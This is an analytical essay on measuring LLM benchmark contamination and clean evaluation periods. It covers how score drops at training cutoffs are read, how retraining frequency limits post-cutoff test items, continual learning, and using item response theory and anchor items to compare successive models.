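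*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found such a pattern with questions generated from daily news. The accuracy of several models declined gradually in the months before their cutoffs and faster in the months after. Crossing the cutoff cannot have caused the earlier decline, which the paper attributes to too little recent news in the training data. A model's legitimate knowledge can therefore be sparse for the months before the cutoff as well as outdated for the months after it.

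Comparing two models on the same questions does not remove this problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) used forecasting questions from late 2024, before one model's cutoff and after another's, to show that question difficulty did not explain the difference in scores. However, the model with the later cutoff also had more legitimate background knowledge of that period.

Some tasks require more recent knowledge than others. A new LeetCode contest problem rarely requires knowing what happened last month, so a lack of recent knowledge cannot plausibly explain a fall in scores from 60% to almost nothing. Forecasting depends heavily on current knowledge, so the third premise is usually false for forecasting tests.

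### Five models and questions from after their cutoffs

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied the usual check to questions where it should detect no leakage. They used forecasting questions that the benchmark ForecastBench had collected from prediction markets and similar websites. For each of five leading models, they kept only the questions decided at least 30 days after the model's published cutoff, split them at the median date, and compared the earlier half with the later half. If no outcome is in the training data, leakage cannot favor the earlier half.

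Some questions are harder than others, so they scored each forecast against the crowd's. If *c* is the crowd's forecast, *P* the model's, and *Y* the outcome (0 or 1), the score is

*s* = (*c* − *Y*)² − (*P* − *Y*)²

The score *s* is the crowd's Brier score minus the model's, so higher is better. If the crowd's forecast is 0.6, the model's is 0.8 and the event happens, *s* is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. The gap is the average *s* for the earlier half minus the average for the later half, and a positive gap is supposed to be a sign of leakage.

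Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) had gaps between 0.044 and 0.061, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017. It had the latest cutoff, January 2026, and therefore the shortest run of usable questions. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the period those questions covered, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the gap depends on how long a period the questions cover. A longer period contains a bigger contrast between questions near the cutoff and questions far from it.

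This is good evidence that the usual check can raise false alarms, though recency may not be the only cause. A longer period also leaves more time for the mix of questions to change, or for the crowd to get better at forecasting.

A more serious worry is that training data may run past the published cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie assume that it doesn't, and they argue that a model with later data would have kept its gap in the common period, but that isn't necessarily true. GPT-5.5's cutoff was December 1, 2025, so moving to the common period removed only the questions decided in roughly the first two months of 2026, and its gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. Either recency or training data that ran two months past the cutoff could explain this fall. OpenAI's disclosure that data collection for GPT-6 Astra continued until 98 days after the published cutoff makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.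 Repeating the test with only questions decided after each model's release would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why more data does not separate the causes

Zhang and Stadie also prove a theorem that does not depend on these five models. It concerns an evaluator who has only a model's forecasts, the outcomes, the dates and a measure of each question's difficulty.

Let *m*(*x*, *g*) be the model's average Brier score on questions of difficulty *x* at distance *g* from the cutoff, where negative *g* means before it. Then

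*m*(*x*, *g*) = *m*₀(*x*, *g*) − *L*(*x*, *g*)

Here *m*₀ is the honest score, which the model would get from legitimate information alone. It depends on the model's skill and can vary with *g* in any way, which accounts for any effect of recency. *L* is the amount by which leakage lowers the Brier score, and it is zero or more before the cutoff and exactly zero after it.

The evaluator sees the honest score *m*₀ directly on questions from after the cutoff, but sees only *m*₀ − *L* on older questions, where *L* is the effect of leakage. Suppose the average score on older questions is 0.15. The honest score could be 0.15 with no leakage, 0.22 with leakage of 0.07, or 0.25 with leakage of 0.10. The forecasts and outcomes would be identical in all three cases.

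The inflation *B* is the average of *L* over the questions from before the cutoff. If *m̄* is the average observed score on those questions, then all that the data establish is

0 ≤ *B* ≤ 1 − *m̄*

In the example, *B* can be anything from 0 to 0.85. For any fraction *t* between 0 and 1, suppose the honest score is *m* + *t*(1 − *m*) and the leakage is *t*(1 − *m*). Their difference is always *m*, so every choice of *t* fits the data equally well, and these choices cover the whole range.

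More questions give a more precise estimate of *m̄*, but they don't show how much of it comes from honest performance and how much from leakage. An evaluator with ten thousand questions might know that *m̄* is 0.150 instead of somewhere between 0.13 and 0.17, but would know no more about that split.

The top of the range is far-fetched, since an honest score of 1 would mean complete confidence in the wrong answer every time. An evaluator could reasonably assume that the model's honest score would be no worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. That assumption reduces the largest possible inflation in the example to 0.10, but it doesn't come from the data, and 0.10 is still larger than any of the gaps in the five-model check.

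The theorem holds for any score with a fixed maximum. If a coding model solves 70% of older problems, its rate without leakage could be anywhere from 0% to 70%. Narrowing that range requires outside information, such as a comparable model known to be free of leakage. Zhang and Stadie build estimators on this idea and test them on models with deliberately planted leakage.

The theorem therefore weakens the early coding studies less than it may seem to. Zhang and Stadie object that recency could also explain the before-and-after gap in Roberts and colleagues' study. That objection is fair if the gap is considered alone, but the GitHub counts and LiveCodeBench's comparisons with other models and another website provide the kind of outside information the theorem requires.

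### Reading a drop

If a model scores lower on items from after its cutoff, its score on older items overstates how well it does on newer ones, even if the cause of the drop is unknown. Someone who wants to know how the model will handle next month's problems therefore has enough reason to prefer the post-cutoff score.

Attributing a fall in scores to memorization requires a comparison whose result can't be explained by harder items or recency. The best evidence is that a model's score drops at its own cutoff while other models hold steady on the same items, or that the model does better on widely copied items only when they are from before the cutoff. The shape of the drop is weaker evidence. Leakage should end at the cutoff while the effect of recency is gradual, but a blurred cutoff makes the two look more alike. A sudden fall of tens of points on contest problems is strong evidence of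 contamination, whereas a gap of 0.05 in Brier score on forecasting questions, with no comparison, is almost no evidence of it.

### Reading a flat line

Flat scores across the cutoff show only that the factors raising or lowering scores had about the same net effect on the older and newer items. The benchmark may be clean, the older items may have leaked while the newer ones happened to be easier, or the training data may extend past the published cutoff, so that both sets leaked.

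Averaging can also hide a change. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found only a small difference between forecasts before and after the cutoff, however wide a buffer it left around the date. But when it divided the prediction markets by trading volume, all four Claude models it tested did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on thinly traded ones before the cutoff, and worse on the heavily traded ones after it. The paper attributes this to memorization of prominent events. Recent background knowledge could also contribute, since a model legitimately has more of it about prominent events.

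*InteractBench* (2026), a set of competitive programming problems, looks for a "cliff" by plotting the average score on all problems from a given year onward, and finds only gradual change. Such averages smooth out sudden falls. If a model solved 60% of the problems from each year between 2021 and 2024 but 20% of those from 2025, and each year had the same number of problems, the plotted values would be 52, 50, 47, 40 and 20. The sudden fall would look like a decline that had been speeding up for years.

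In other cases the older and newer items were not comparable. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand online discussions, found no systematic advantage for older material. Its older threads come from Stack Exchange between 2008 and 2018, and its newer ones from Hacker News in early 2026, so any effect of memory cannot be separated from the differences between the two websites. The paper rightly says that the comparison cannot rule out contamination.

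*ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, is less cautious. Fourteen of its fifteen models did at least as well on items from after their cutoffs as on older ones, and the paper concludes that contamination is unlikely to explain their accuracy. For GPT-5.4, the comparison rests on three post-cutoff items, so its score on them could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The evidence is weakest for the most recent models, because hardly any items are newer than their cutoffs.

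## How frequent retraining shrinks the clean period

Since a fall in scores at the cutoff is hard to interpret, evaluators often do best to set the older items aside and report only the score on the newer ones. That requires enough newer items, and frequent retraining may leave too few. The argument runs:

1. A post-cutoff test can use only items that first appeared after the model's training cutoff.
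2. Such items appear at a limited rate.
3. Developers release a model within a few months of its cutoff, and a few months later replace it with one that has a later cutoff.
4. People need to know how good a model is while it is still the current one.
5. Therefore, when the results matter most, evaluators have only a few months' worth of items, and the scores are imprecise.

The first premise restates the eligibility rule. The others are empirical claims, and they hold much better for some subjects and developers than for others.

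### Counting the items

If items appear at a rate of *r* per month, the number that an evaluator can use at time *t* for a model with cutoff *c* is

*n* = *r*(*t* − *c*)

The part in brackets is the clean period, in months.

LiveCodeBench gives a realistic value for *r*. Its 1,055 programming problems come from the 24 months between May 2023 and April 2025, an average of about 44 a month. The rate was about 39 a month up to May 2024 and 49 a month after that. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reports scores for only the latest part of the collection, from January 1 to May 1, 2025. At the average rate, that window would hold about 176 problems.

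A score from so few problems has a wide margin of error. If a model solves a fraction *p* of *n* problems, the 95% confidence interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table applies this formula to a model that solves 70% of the problems, supposing someone still added 44 problems a month.

| Clean period on release day | Problems | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 126 days (GPT-6 Astra, from its published cutoff) | 182 | ±7 points |
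| 63 days (Claude Fable 5.1) | 91 | ±9 points |
| 28 days (GPT-6 Astra, from its last reported data collection) | 40 | ±14 points |

With 40 problems, a measured score of 70% is compatible with a true rate between 56% and 84%. The width of this interval shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so an evaluator needs a clean period four times as long to halve it.

Comparing two models on the same problems is a little easier, because luck with the choice of problems affects both. If their scores differ by δ, and *d* is the fraction of problems that exactly one of them solves, the standard error of the difference is √((*d* − δ²)/*n*). If *d* is 20%, 91 problems can distinguish two models only when their scores differ by about 9 points. Leading models often differ by less than 5 points, and detecting even a 5-point difference takes about 300 problems, or seven months of contests.

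### Whether the gap before release is closing

On release day, the clean period is the gap between the cutoff and the release. Paleka and colleagues observed in 2025 that this gap was shrinking. The table below gives the gap for twelve models, starting with the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Where a developer gives only the month of a cutoff, the count starts from the last day of that month, so the true gap could be up to a month longer.

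Most of the dates come from the developers. Those for the Fable models are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and its pages for later models, except the release date for Fable 5.2, which is the day it reached Google's cloud service, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Release dates for the Gemini models are from Google's developer changelog. Their cutoffs are from a Google training data summary (2026) and three Google DeepMind model cards, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, except the cutoff for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is from a secondary list, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026). The dates for GPT-5.5 are from the same list, and those for GPT-5.2 are from a reseller's page, OhMyGPT's *gpt-5.2*.

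| Model | Training cutoff | Release date | Gap in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August snapshot) | October 2023 | August 6, 2024 | 280 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | January 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 291 |
| GPT-5.2 | August 31, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 102 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 1, 2025 | April 23, 2026 | 143 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | May 19, 2026 | 473 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 129 |
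| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | July 21, 2026 | 112 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | August 13, 2026 | 135 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 155 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 126 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 132 |

Gaps of nine months or more seem to have become rare, but the gaps in the table have not declined steadily since the end of 2025. OpenAI's gap rose from 102 days to 143, then fell to 126. The seven models released from June 2026 onward have a median gap of 129 days, a little over four months, and only Fable 5.1 is far below that. These twelve models are not a random sample, so they support little more than the conclusion that the gap is usually about four months and sometimes two.

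The table also shows why the gap rises and falls. Developers often release several models with the same cutoff, and the gap grows with each release. In six weeks, Google released three Flash models with a March 2026 cutoff, and the gap grew from 112 days to 155. The gap grew from 63 days to 132 between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which share a June 2026 cutoff. It falls only when a developer uses a later cutoff, as Google did between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

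A new model does not always bring a new cutoff, which weakens the third premise. Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, so a problem from February 2026 was usable for all three. Anthropic's four current models as of November 2026 also share a cutoff. Evaluators should therefore track how often the cutoff moves, because how often models are updated, the measure people usually quote, is a poor guide to how fast test items expire.

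Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, and Google Cloud added Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between November 10 and 18. The announcements describe prices, file formats and token limits, but don't include a training cutoff. An evaluator with no other information would have to treat only items newer than the release date as clean, and would have none on the first day.

### What faster releases take away

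A model's clean period at release depends on the gap between its training cutoff and its release. If that gap were four months for every model, more frequent retraining would not change the number of clean items available on release day. It would leave less time for more clean items to accumulate before the next model came out.

Suppose a model comes out *g* months after its cutoff, and a successor with a later cutoff follows *T* months after that. If *r* new problems appear each month, the evaluator has *rg* problems on release day and *r*(*g* + *T*) when the successor arrives. With 44 problems a month and a four-month gap between cutoff and release, yearly releases give the evaluator 704 problems before the model is replaced, and an interval of ±3.4 points at 70% accuracy. Releasing a new model every three months reduces this to 308 problems and widens the interval to ±5.1 points.

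On September 1, 2026, a collection growing at this rate would have held about 308 clean problems for Fable 5, but 91 for Fable 5.1, which was released that day. The other 217 would have predated Fable 5.1's later training cutoff.

With a later cutoff, an evaluator may even have to discard items that the model has probably never seen. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. In one of those domains, moving the boundary from January 2025 to March 2026 removes 14 months of material, or about 616 problems at LiveCodeBench's rate, although the model may have learned very little from that period. The evaluator still has to discard all of it, because Google DeepMind doesn't say which domains these are and a few test items could be in the training data.

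The published gap can also overstate the clean period. The EU's form has a field for the date a developer last collected training data. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google gave the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025, and added that it may periodically update models after this date. The 291 days in the table are therefore an upper limit on that model's clean period, as the 126 days are for GPT-6 Astra.

### Comparing several models

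A comparison has fewer items still, because every item must be newer than the latest cutoff in the group:

*n* = *r*(*t* − *c*max)

On November 9, 2026, the hypothetical collection would have held 322 clean problems for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 279 for GPT-6 Astra and 191 for Claude Fable 5.2. A comparison of the three could use only the 191 that are clean for all of them. Adding a model with a later cutoff removes problems for every model already in the comparison, including those tested months earlier. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring each model on its own clean problems, but then a model may score higher only because its problems were easier.

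Douven (2026) ran into this problem with forecasts in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*. Fifteen models gave probabilities for 208 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. The outcomes became known between June 2024 and March 2026. The latest training cutoff Douven lists for the models is August 2025, and only 48 of the outcomes became known after September 1, 2025. Douven collected 46 more questions that met the same criteria, for a clean set of 94.

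The models ranked quite differently on the two sets of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rose from fourteenth to sixth. Douven also averaged the forecasts of the ten commercial models and, separately, those of five small models that can run on a personal computer. The small models' averaged forecasts had a Brier score 35.8% higher (worse) than the commercial models' on the full set, but only 8.9% higher on the clean one.

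Douven attributes the narrower gap to the removal of contaminated questions, and points out that it was also narrow (13.4%) on the original 48 questions alone. This rules out the 46 extra questions as the cause, but doesn't establish that contamination was, because the 48 are still the newest questions in the collection. Most of the commercial models have later cutoffs, so their more recent knowledge would also help them on questions from late 2024 and early 2025, and would help less on questions from after every model's cutoff. Contamination is probably only part of the explanation.

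The clean ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. On the 94 clean questions, the average of all 15 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 you would get by always answering 0.5, and was on the right side of 50% only 51% of the time. When models are this close to guessing, their order will change a lot between any two sets of questions, contaminated or not. With only 15 models, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0 to 0.8. The 48 questions that appear in both sets also raise the correlation somewhat.

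The clean set was also not clean for all fifteen models. Douven lists August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that is its reliable cutoff, and its training data runs to January 2026. Only questions that resolved in February or March 2026 would then qualify. If the original 48 questions were evenly spread over the seven months, about 14 would remain, so correcting one model's date would remove about 70% of the shared set. Sonnet 4.6 doesn't seem to have gained much from the extra months, since it correctly answered only 44% of the questions from after its listed cutoff. Douven also gives GPT-5.2 a cutoff of September 2024, almost a year earlier than the reseller does, but the clean set begins just late enough for either date.

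### Forecasts that take months to resolve

A programming problem is ready to use on the day it appears. A forecasting question is not, because the evaluator has to wait for the outcome. If a question opens after the cutoff and runs for *h* months, nobody can score the answer before *c* + *h*. The number of usable questions at time *t* is therefore

*n* = *r*(*t* − *c* − *h*)

or zero if *t* is earlier than *c* + *h*.

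Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two months after its training cutoff. On that day, a backtest could have used one-month questions that opened in July, but no three-month questions, because the first of those resolved at the end of September. The first six-month questions resolve at the end of December 2026, after Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had a longer gap between its cutoff and its replacement, so its first six-month questions resolved a month before Fable 5.1 came out.

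Writing more questions does not help here, because *h* is subtracted from the clean period before the result is multiplied by *r*. For example, a test of one-year forecasts has no clean questions until a year after the cutoff, however many the evaluator writes.

FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* says that the company's backtests of current models reach back a few months. To backtest events from a year or more ago, the company would have to use the previous generation of models, which it says would drastically reduce quality. Its product, Stockfisher, forecasts company revenues, margins and payouts to 2030 and 2035. FutureSearch acknowledges that its benchmark questions last only months, and that accuracy on them does not translate directly to the forecasts it sells.

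A looser rule keeps more questions. Douven requires only that a question resolved after the cutoff, even if it opened long before. But a short clean period creates another problem, which Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. Suppose that in November an evaluator looks for questions that have already resolved, and finds one from July about whether a company will replace its chief executive within a year. If the answer were no, the question would still be open, so a model with access to the selection rule can deduce that the answer is yes without forecasting anything.

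Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered from the fact that they had resolved early. They recommend using a question only once an evaluator could have confirmed any of its possible answers. This rule would exclude the chief executive question until the following July. The rule is sound, but it means that evaluators can't shorten the wait by choosing long-term questions that happened to resolve quickly.

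### Waiting for more items

All of this assumes that evaluators need results soon. A snapshot's clean period grows for as long as they can run it. Anthropic plans to keep Fable 5 available until at least June 9, 2027. By then, a collection growing by 44 problems a month would hold about 714 from after the model's cutoff, enough for an interval of ±3.4 points. Evaluators can keep running open-weight models without such a deadline.

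This fully answers the argument for some purposes. A researcher studying whether larger models memorize more can wait a year for good data, but a company choosing a model this month or a government institute deciding whether a model is safe to release can't. For them, the precise result arrives after the decision, and its value depends on how well it applies to the models released since.

Waiting also requires the developer to keep the old model available, and Google often does so only briefly. It released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025 and shut it down on March 9, 2026, less than four months later. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and since October 8 it has redirected requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An evaluator who continued a test of Gemini 3.7 Flash in mid-October would have received answers from the newer model under the old name.

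The two models in that case share a March 2026 cutoff, so the test's boundary would have stayed correct. On the same day, however, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which moved the cutoff from January 2025 to March 2026. A test that kept the old boundary would then have included 14 months of material that the new model could have trained on. The score might well have risen, and an evaluator who hadn't read the changelog would not have known why.

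Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, still listed Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash in mid-November. Evaluators can sometimes find an older model there, but they should check which model is answering before adding new results to old ones.

### Writing items faster

The other way to get more items is to raise *r*. LiveCodeBench's rate of 44 a month reflects how many suitable contest problems three websites published and how many the researchers kept. To measure Fable 5.1's accuracy to within ±3 points on release day, an evaluator would have needed about 900 problems from July and August 2026, which is ten times LiveCodeBench's rate.

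Some subjects already supply that many. Li and colleagues drew their biomedical tasks from a shortlist of 2,131 papers from three months, or about 700 a month before the final selection. In forecasting, FutureSearch went from about 150 questions in its first set to 1,500 in its second. It also stores between 10,000 and 20,000 web pages for each question at the time of the forecast, for its agents to search later. The second premise is therefore much weaker for subjects where a lot of new material appears every day.

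But the formula for the interval assumes that the items are independent, and automation makes that less likely. A program can easily produce ten questions from one news story, and a model that misunderstood the story may get all ten wrong. If each story yields *k* questions and the correlation between results on the same story is ρ, then *n* questions are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten questions per story and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 questions are worth about 182. That is no more than LiveCodeBench's rate would supply in four months without any automation.

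Automatically written questions can also be poor ones. Paleka and colleagues looked at forecasting datasets that programs had generated after the events, from news reports. News mostly covers things that happened, so the questions favor events that happened. A company that shuts down stops appearing in the news, so the programs never write questions about its later results, although those questions would have been reasonable to ask in advance.

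Some of the questions are so specific that they were clearly written after the event. One is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that dataset consists of such questions, though they admit that the judgment is subjective. They also found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting shortcuts. Using a large number of such questions makes the score more precise, but it still measures something other than forecasting ability.

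The developers of these datasets tried to balance them by slightly altering questions to reverse the answers. Paleka and colleagues consider this only a partial fix, because the altered questions are just as specific. Automation therefore helps most where a program can start from material that people produced for other reasons, such as contest problems or research papers, and can check the result. Automation can't make events happen sooner, so for forecasts it can only fill a short clean period with questions that resolve quickly.

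### A model that never stops learning

Retraining could in principle become so frequent that there are no separate releases. In continual learning, a model's weights change while people are using it, as it learns from new documents or from its conversations. Looking something up on the web or recalling an earlier chat does not count, because neither changes the weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, continual learning had not yet arrived at scale for leading models as of January 2026, and the models in the table above all still have a fixed cutoff.

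If a model learned everything immediately, its cutoff would always be today, so *t* − *c* and the number of clean items would both be zero, whatever the rate *r*. A more realistic system would need some time to take in new material. If it lags behind the world by a fixed period ℓ, the evaluator always has *r*ℓ clean items, and waiting doesn't add more. With a lag of a week and 44 problems a month, the evaluator has ten problems and an interval of ±28 points.

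Even those ten would be hard to reuse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that if a model learns from its interactions, evaluating it becomes part of its training. An evaluator who asks the same questions on Monday and Friday may get better answers on Friday because the model learned from Monday's test. Results would also go out of date even if no new version were announced, since there is no natural point at which the model becomes a different one. The Initiative compares this to a half-life, since after enough further learning the evaluation report no longer describes the current model.

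Much of this would depend on what the developer offers. A company could save a copy of the weights every week and let evaluators test the copies. Like any snapshot, each copy would have a fixed cutoff, the day it was saved, and its clean period would grow from zero after that. The Initiative suggests related measures, including logs of what a model has learned since its evaluation and limits on how far it may drift before it must be tested again, but it describes none of them as fully developed.

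Backtesting a model would be impossible without saved copies of it. FutureSearch compares a model with no saved copies to a human trader. Investors can't test what a trader would have done before the 2016 Brexit vote, because the trader can't forget the result, so they judge the trader on future decisions instead.

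## How long a clean score stays informative

A clean score, however precise, measures one model on material from a few months. People use it to predict how that model will do on later material, and often how its successor will do, but it is a much better guide to the tested model's performance than to its successor's.

### The same model on later material

A model snapshot's weights stay fixed while the material people give it changes. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how quickly old scores stop predicting new ones. They ran 19 open-weight models and variants on 12 datasets of dated items, including biomedical questions, patents, court citations and software vulnerabilities. They scored each model on each period's items separately, then used earlier scores to predict later ones.

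The prediction error grew steadily with the age of the score. Most benchmarks average items from all dates, and that average predicted the next period's score less accurately than the latest score alone. The table gives the average error in points. The last column covers LiveCodeBench, which Thomas and colleagues analyzed separately.

| Prediction for the next period | Dated datasets, yearly | Dated datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
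| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest period only | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Weighted average favoring recent periods | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |

Using only the latest score cut the error by about a third for yearly predictions, a fifth for monthly ones and 45% on LiveCodeBench. But a single month's score can be noisy, and on the dated datasets, an average that gave older months progressively less weight did better than the latest month alone.

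On LiveCodeBench, the error rose from about 8 points for a monthly score that was one month old to about 19 for one that was twelve months old. Chance differences between each month's problems could explain nearly all of the 8 points. With 44 problems a month, a model with a constant true success rate of 70% would get scores about 8 points apart, on average, in any two months. These chance differences don't grow with time, so they can't explain the rise to 19.

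Some of LiveCodeBench's problems are older than the models' cutoffs, so memorization could also have made old scores misleading. Thomas and colleagues checked this by using only post-cutoff months, both for the scores they predicted and for those they used as predictors. Using the latest score still cut the error by 39%. Clean scores therefore also become less informative over time, perhaps because the contests got harder.

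How fast clean scores age depends heavily on the subject. A year-old score is probably still useful for classifying patents but is not much use for contest programming. On the dated datasets, even the 90th-percentile error grew by only 2.5 points as scores aged from one month to four years. An old score can be too high or too low. As the material got newer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did better on questions about news articles and worse at predicting scientific citations.

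### Why the future is harder than the past

Thomas and colleagues also ran an experiment on how well models transfer between periods. For each of three public collections of web text, they trained a separate small model, with 411 million weights, on each year's text alone. They then measured its loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, on text from every year. Some years' text is harder to predict than others', so they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

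*excess loss*(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*)

Excess loss grew with the distance between the training year and the test year, and it grew faster when the training year came first. For example, a model trained on text from 2015 and tested on text from 2020 would typically have higher excess loss than one trained on 2020 and tested on 2015. A likely reason is that people writing in 2020 still mention the events and products of 2015, but people writing in 2015 couldn't mention later ones.

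This matters because people use models on material from after their training. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the models are tiny, each was trained on only one year of text, and the experiment measured loss, not benchmark scores.

### When only the ranking matters

Someone choosing between two models can often rely on an older score, because a change in the material tends to affect both models in the same way. When Thomas and colleagues removed the error that all the models shared, the monthly improvement from using the latest score fell from 19.8% to 3.3%. Choosing the model with the best latest monthly score worked slightly worse than choosing by the pooled average, but Chronos-2, a forecasting model that uses the whole series of past scores, improved the choice.

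Pooling can still give badly misleading results over longer periods. On a task of sorting scientific preprints by subject, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest pooled average in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3 32B in reasoning mode was the best model in 10 of them. The average still included many old papers on which Llama had been better.

### The model that replaces it

A developer's next model may have different weights, training data and post-training, so the previous model's score is weak evidence of how the new one will perform. *The Moving Target* compared three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. Scores changed from one generation to the next by much more than chance would produce, and the paper recommends retesting each materially new release. It doesn't cover closed or larger models, but there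 is no obvious reason to expect their scores to be steadier.

The new model therefore needs a new test, with newer items if its cutoff has moved. This makes the two models' scores hard to compare. Suppose model A scores 70% on problems from the spring, and its successor, model B, scores the same on problems from the autumn. B might be no better than A, or it might be much better and have faced harder problems. As *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out, equal scores on different sets of items represent different levels of ability.

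Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, makes the difficulty precise. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

The predictions depend only on θ − *b*, the difference between ability and difficulty. If the two tests have no model and no item in common, adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty in the second test leaves all the predictions unchanged, so more data would not make the two tests comparable. The evaluator needs a model or a set of items that appears in both.

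### Retesting an old snapshot

The more reliable link is the old model. Suppose the evaluator runs A on the autumn problems and it scores 60%.

| Model | Spring problems | Autumn problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (older) | 70% | 60% |
| B (newer) | 78% (estimated) | 70% |

A hasn't changed, but its score fell from 70% in the spring to 60% in the autumn, so the autumn problems must be harder for it. B scored 70% on those autumn problems, ten points better than A. The Rasch model also estimates how B would have done in the spring without any leakage. A's odds of success fell from 70/30 to 60/40, a factor of 1.56. Multiplying B's autumn odds of 70/30 by 1.56 gives odds of 3.63, or a 78% success rate. The evaluator can't measure this rate directly if the spring problems predate B's cutoff.

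Any item that is clean for B is also clean for A, which has the earlier cutoff, so contamination is not a special problem for this method. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the same principle, with models as the link, to put different parts of a large benchmark on one scale. It notes that when the test-takers are people, having all of them answer every item is rarely feasible. A model snapshot also retains nothing from one test when it is run on another.

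The estimate of 78% has a wide 95% interval, from about 64% to 88%, with 100 problems in each test and the three measured scores treated as independent. The ten-point difference on the autumn problems is the better result to report, because it uses only two of those scores and doesn't depend on the Rasch model. On subjects that require current knowledge, part of that difference would come from B's newer training data. The method also requires that A still be available, and Google, for example, has withdrawn some models within months.

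One old snapshot may not be enough, because the difficulty may have changed by different amounts for weak and strong models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined such a case using seven models with results on both the original and revised versions of a test by the research organization METR. The test measures a model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating the new results to the old had a slope of 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a model with twice another's horizon on the original version would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the revised one. Costa calculates that seven models are enough to reliably detect only departures of about 25% from a slope of 1. By the same calculation, detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models,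 and few evaluators will have that many snapshots to retest.

### Anchor items and their contamination

The other way to link the two tests is to include the same anchor items in both. If B does better than A on the anchors, the evaluator attributes the difference to ability and uses it to work out how difficult the other items were. This requires only the old model's recorded answers, not access to the model.

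In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues found that the method works well under favorable conditions. They estimated each anchor's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then kept those values fixed as they added other datasets. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted models' scores on the full datasets to within 2 to 3 points. On one of their two collections, they needed about 100 reference models to get reliable results. They simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order, so their results don't show what happens when later models have trained on earlier anchors.

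Training on the anchors can ruin the comparison even when the new problems are clean. Suppose the anchors are a representative sample of the spring problems. A scores 70% on them. B would score 78% without having trained on them, but it has, and it scores 90%. B therefore appears to be 20 points better than A instead of 8. B scores only 70% on the autumn problems, so they appear far harder than they are. The same calculation predicts that A would score 38% on them, when it would really score 60%.

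Public anchors make this hard to avoid. An anchor must be old enough to have been in the first test and new enough to postdate B's cutoff. Once that cutoff passes the date of the first test, no public item can be both. Public anchors therefore stay clean mainly when the evaluator has little need for them. If the cutoff hasn't moved, as between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2, the evaluator can give the new model the whole of the old test.

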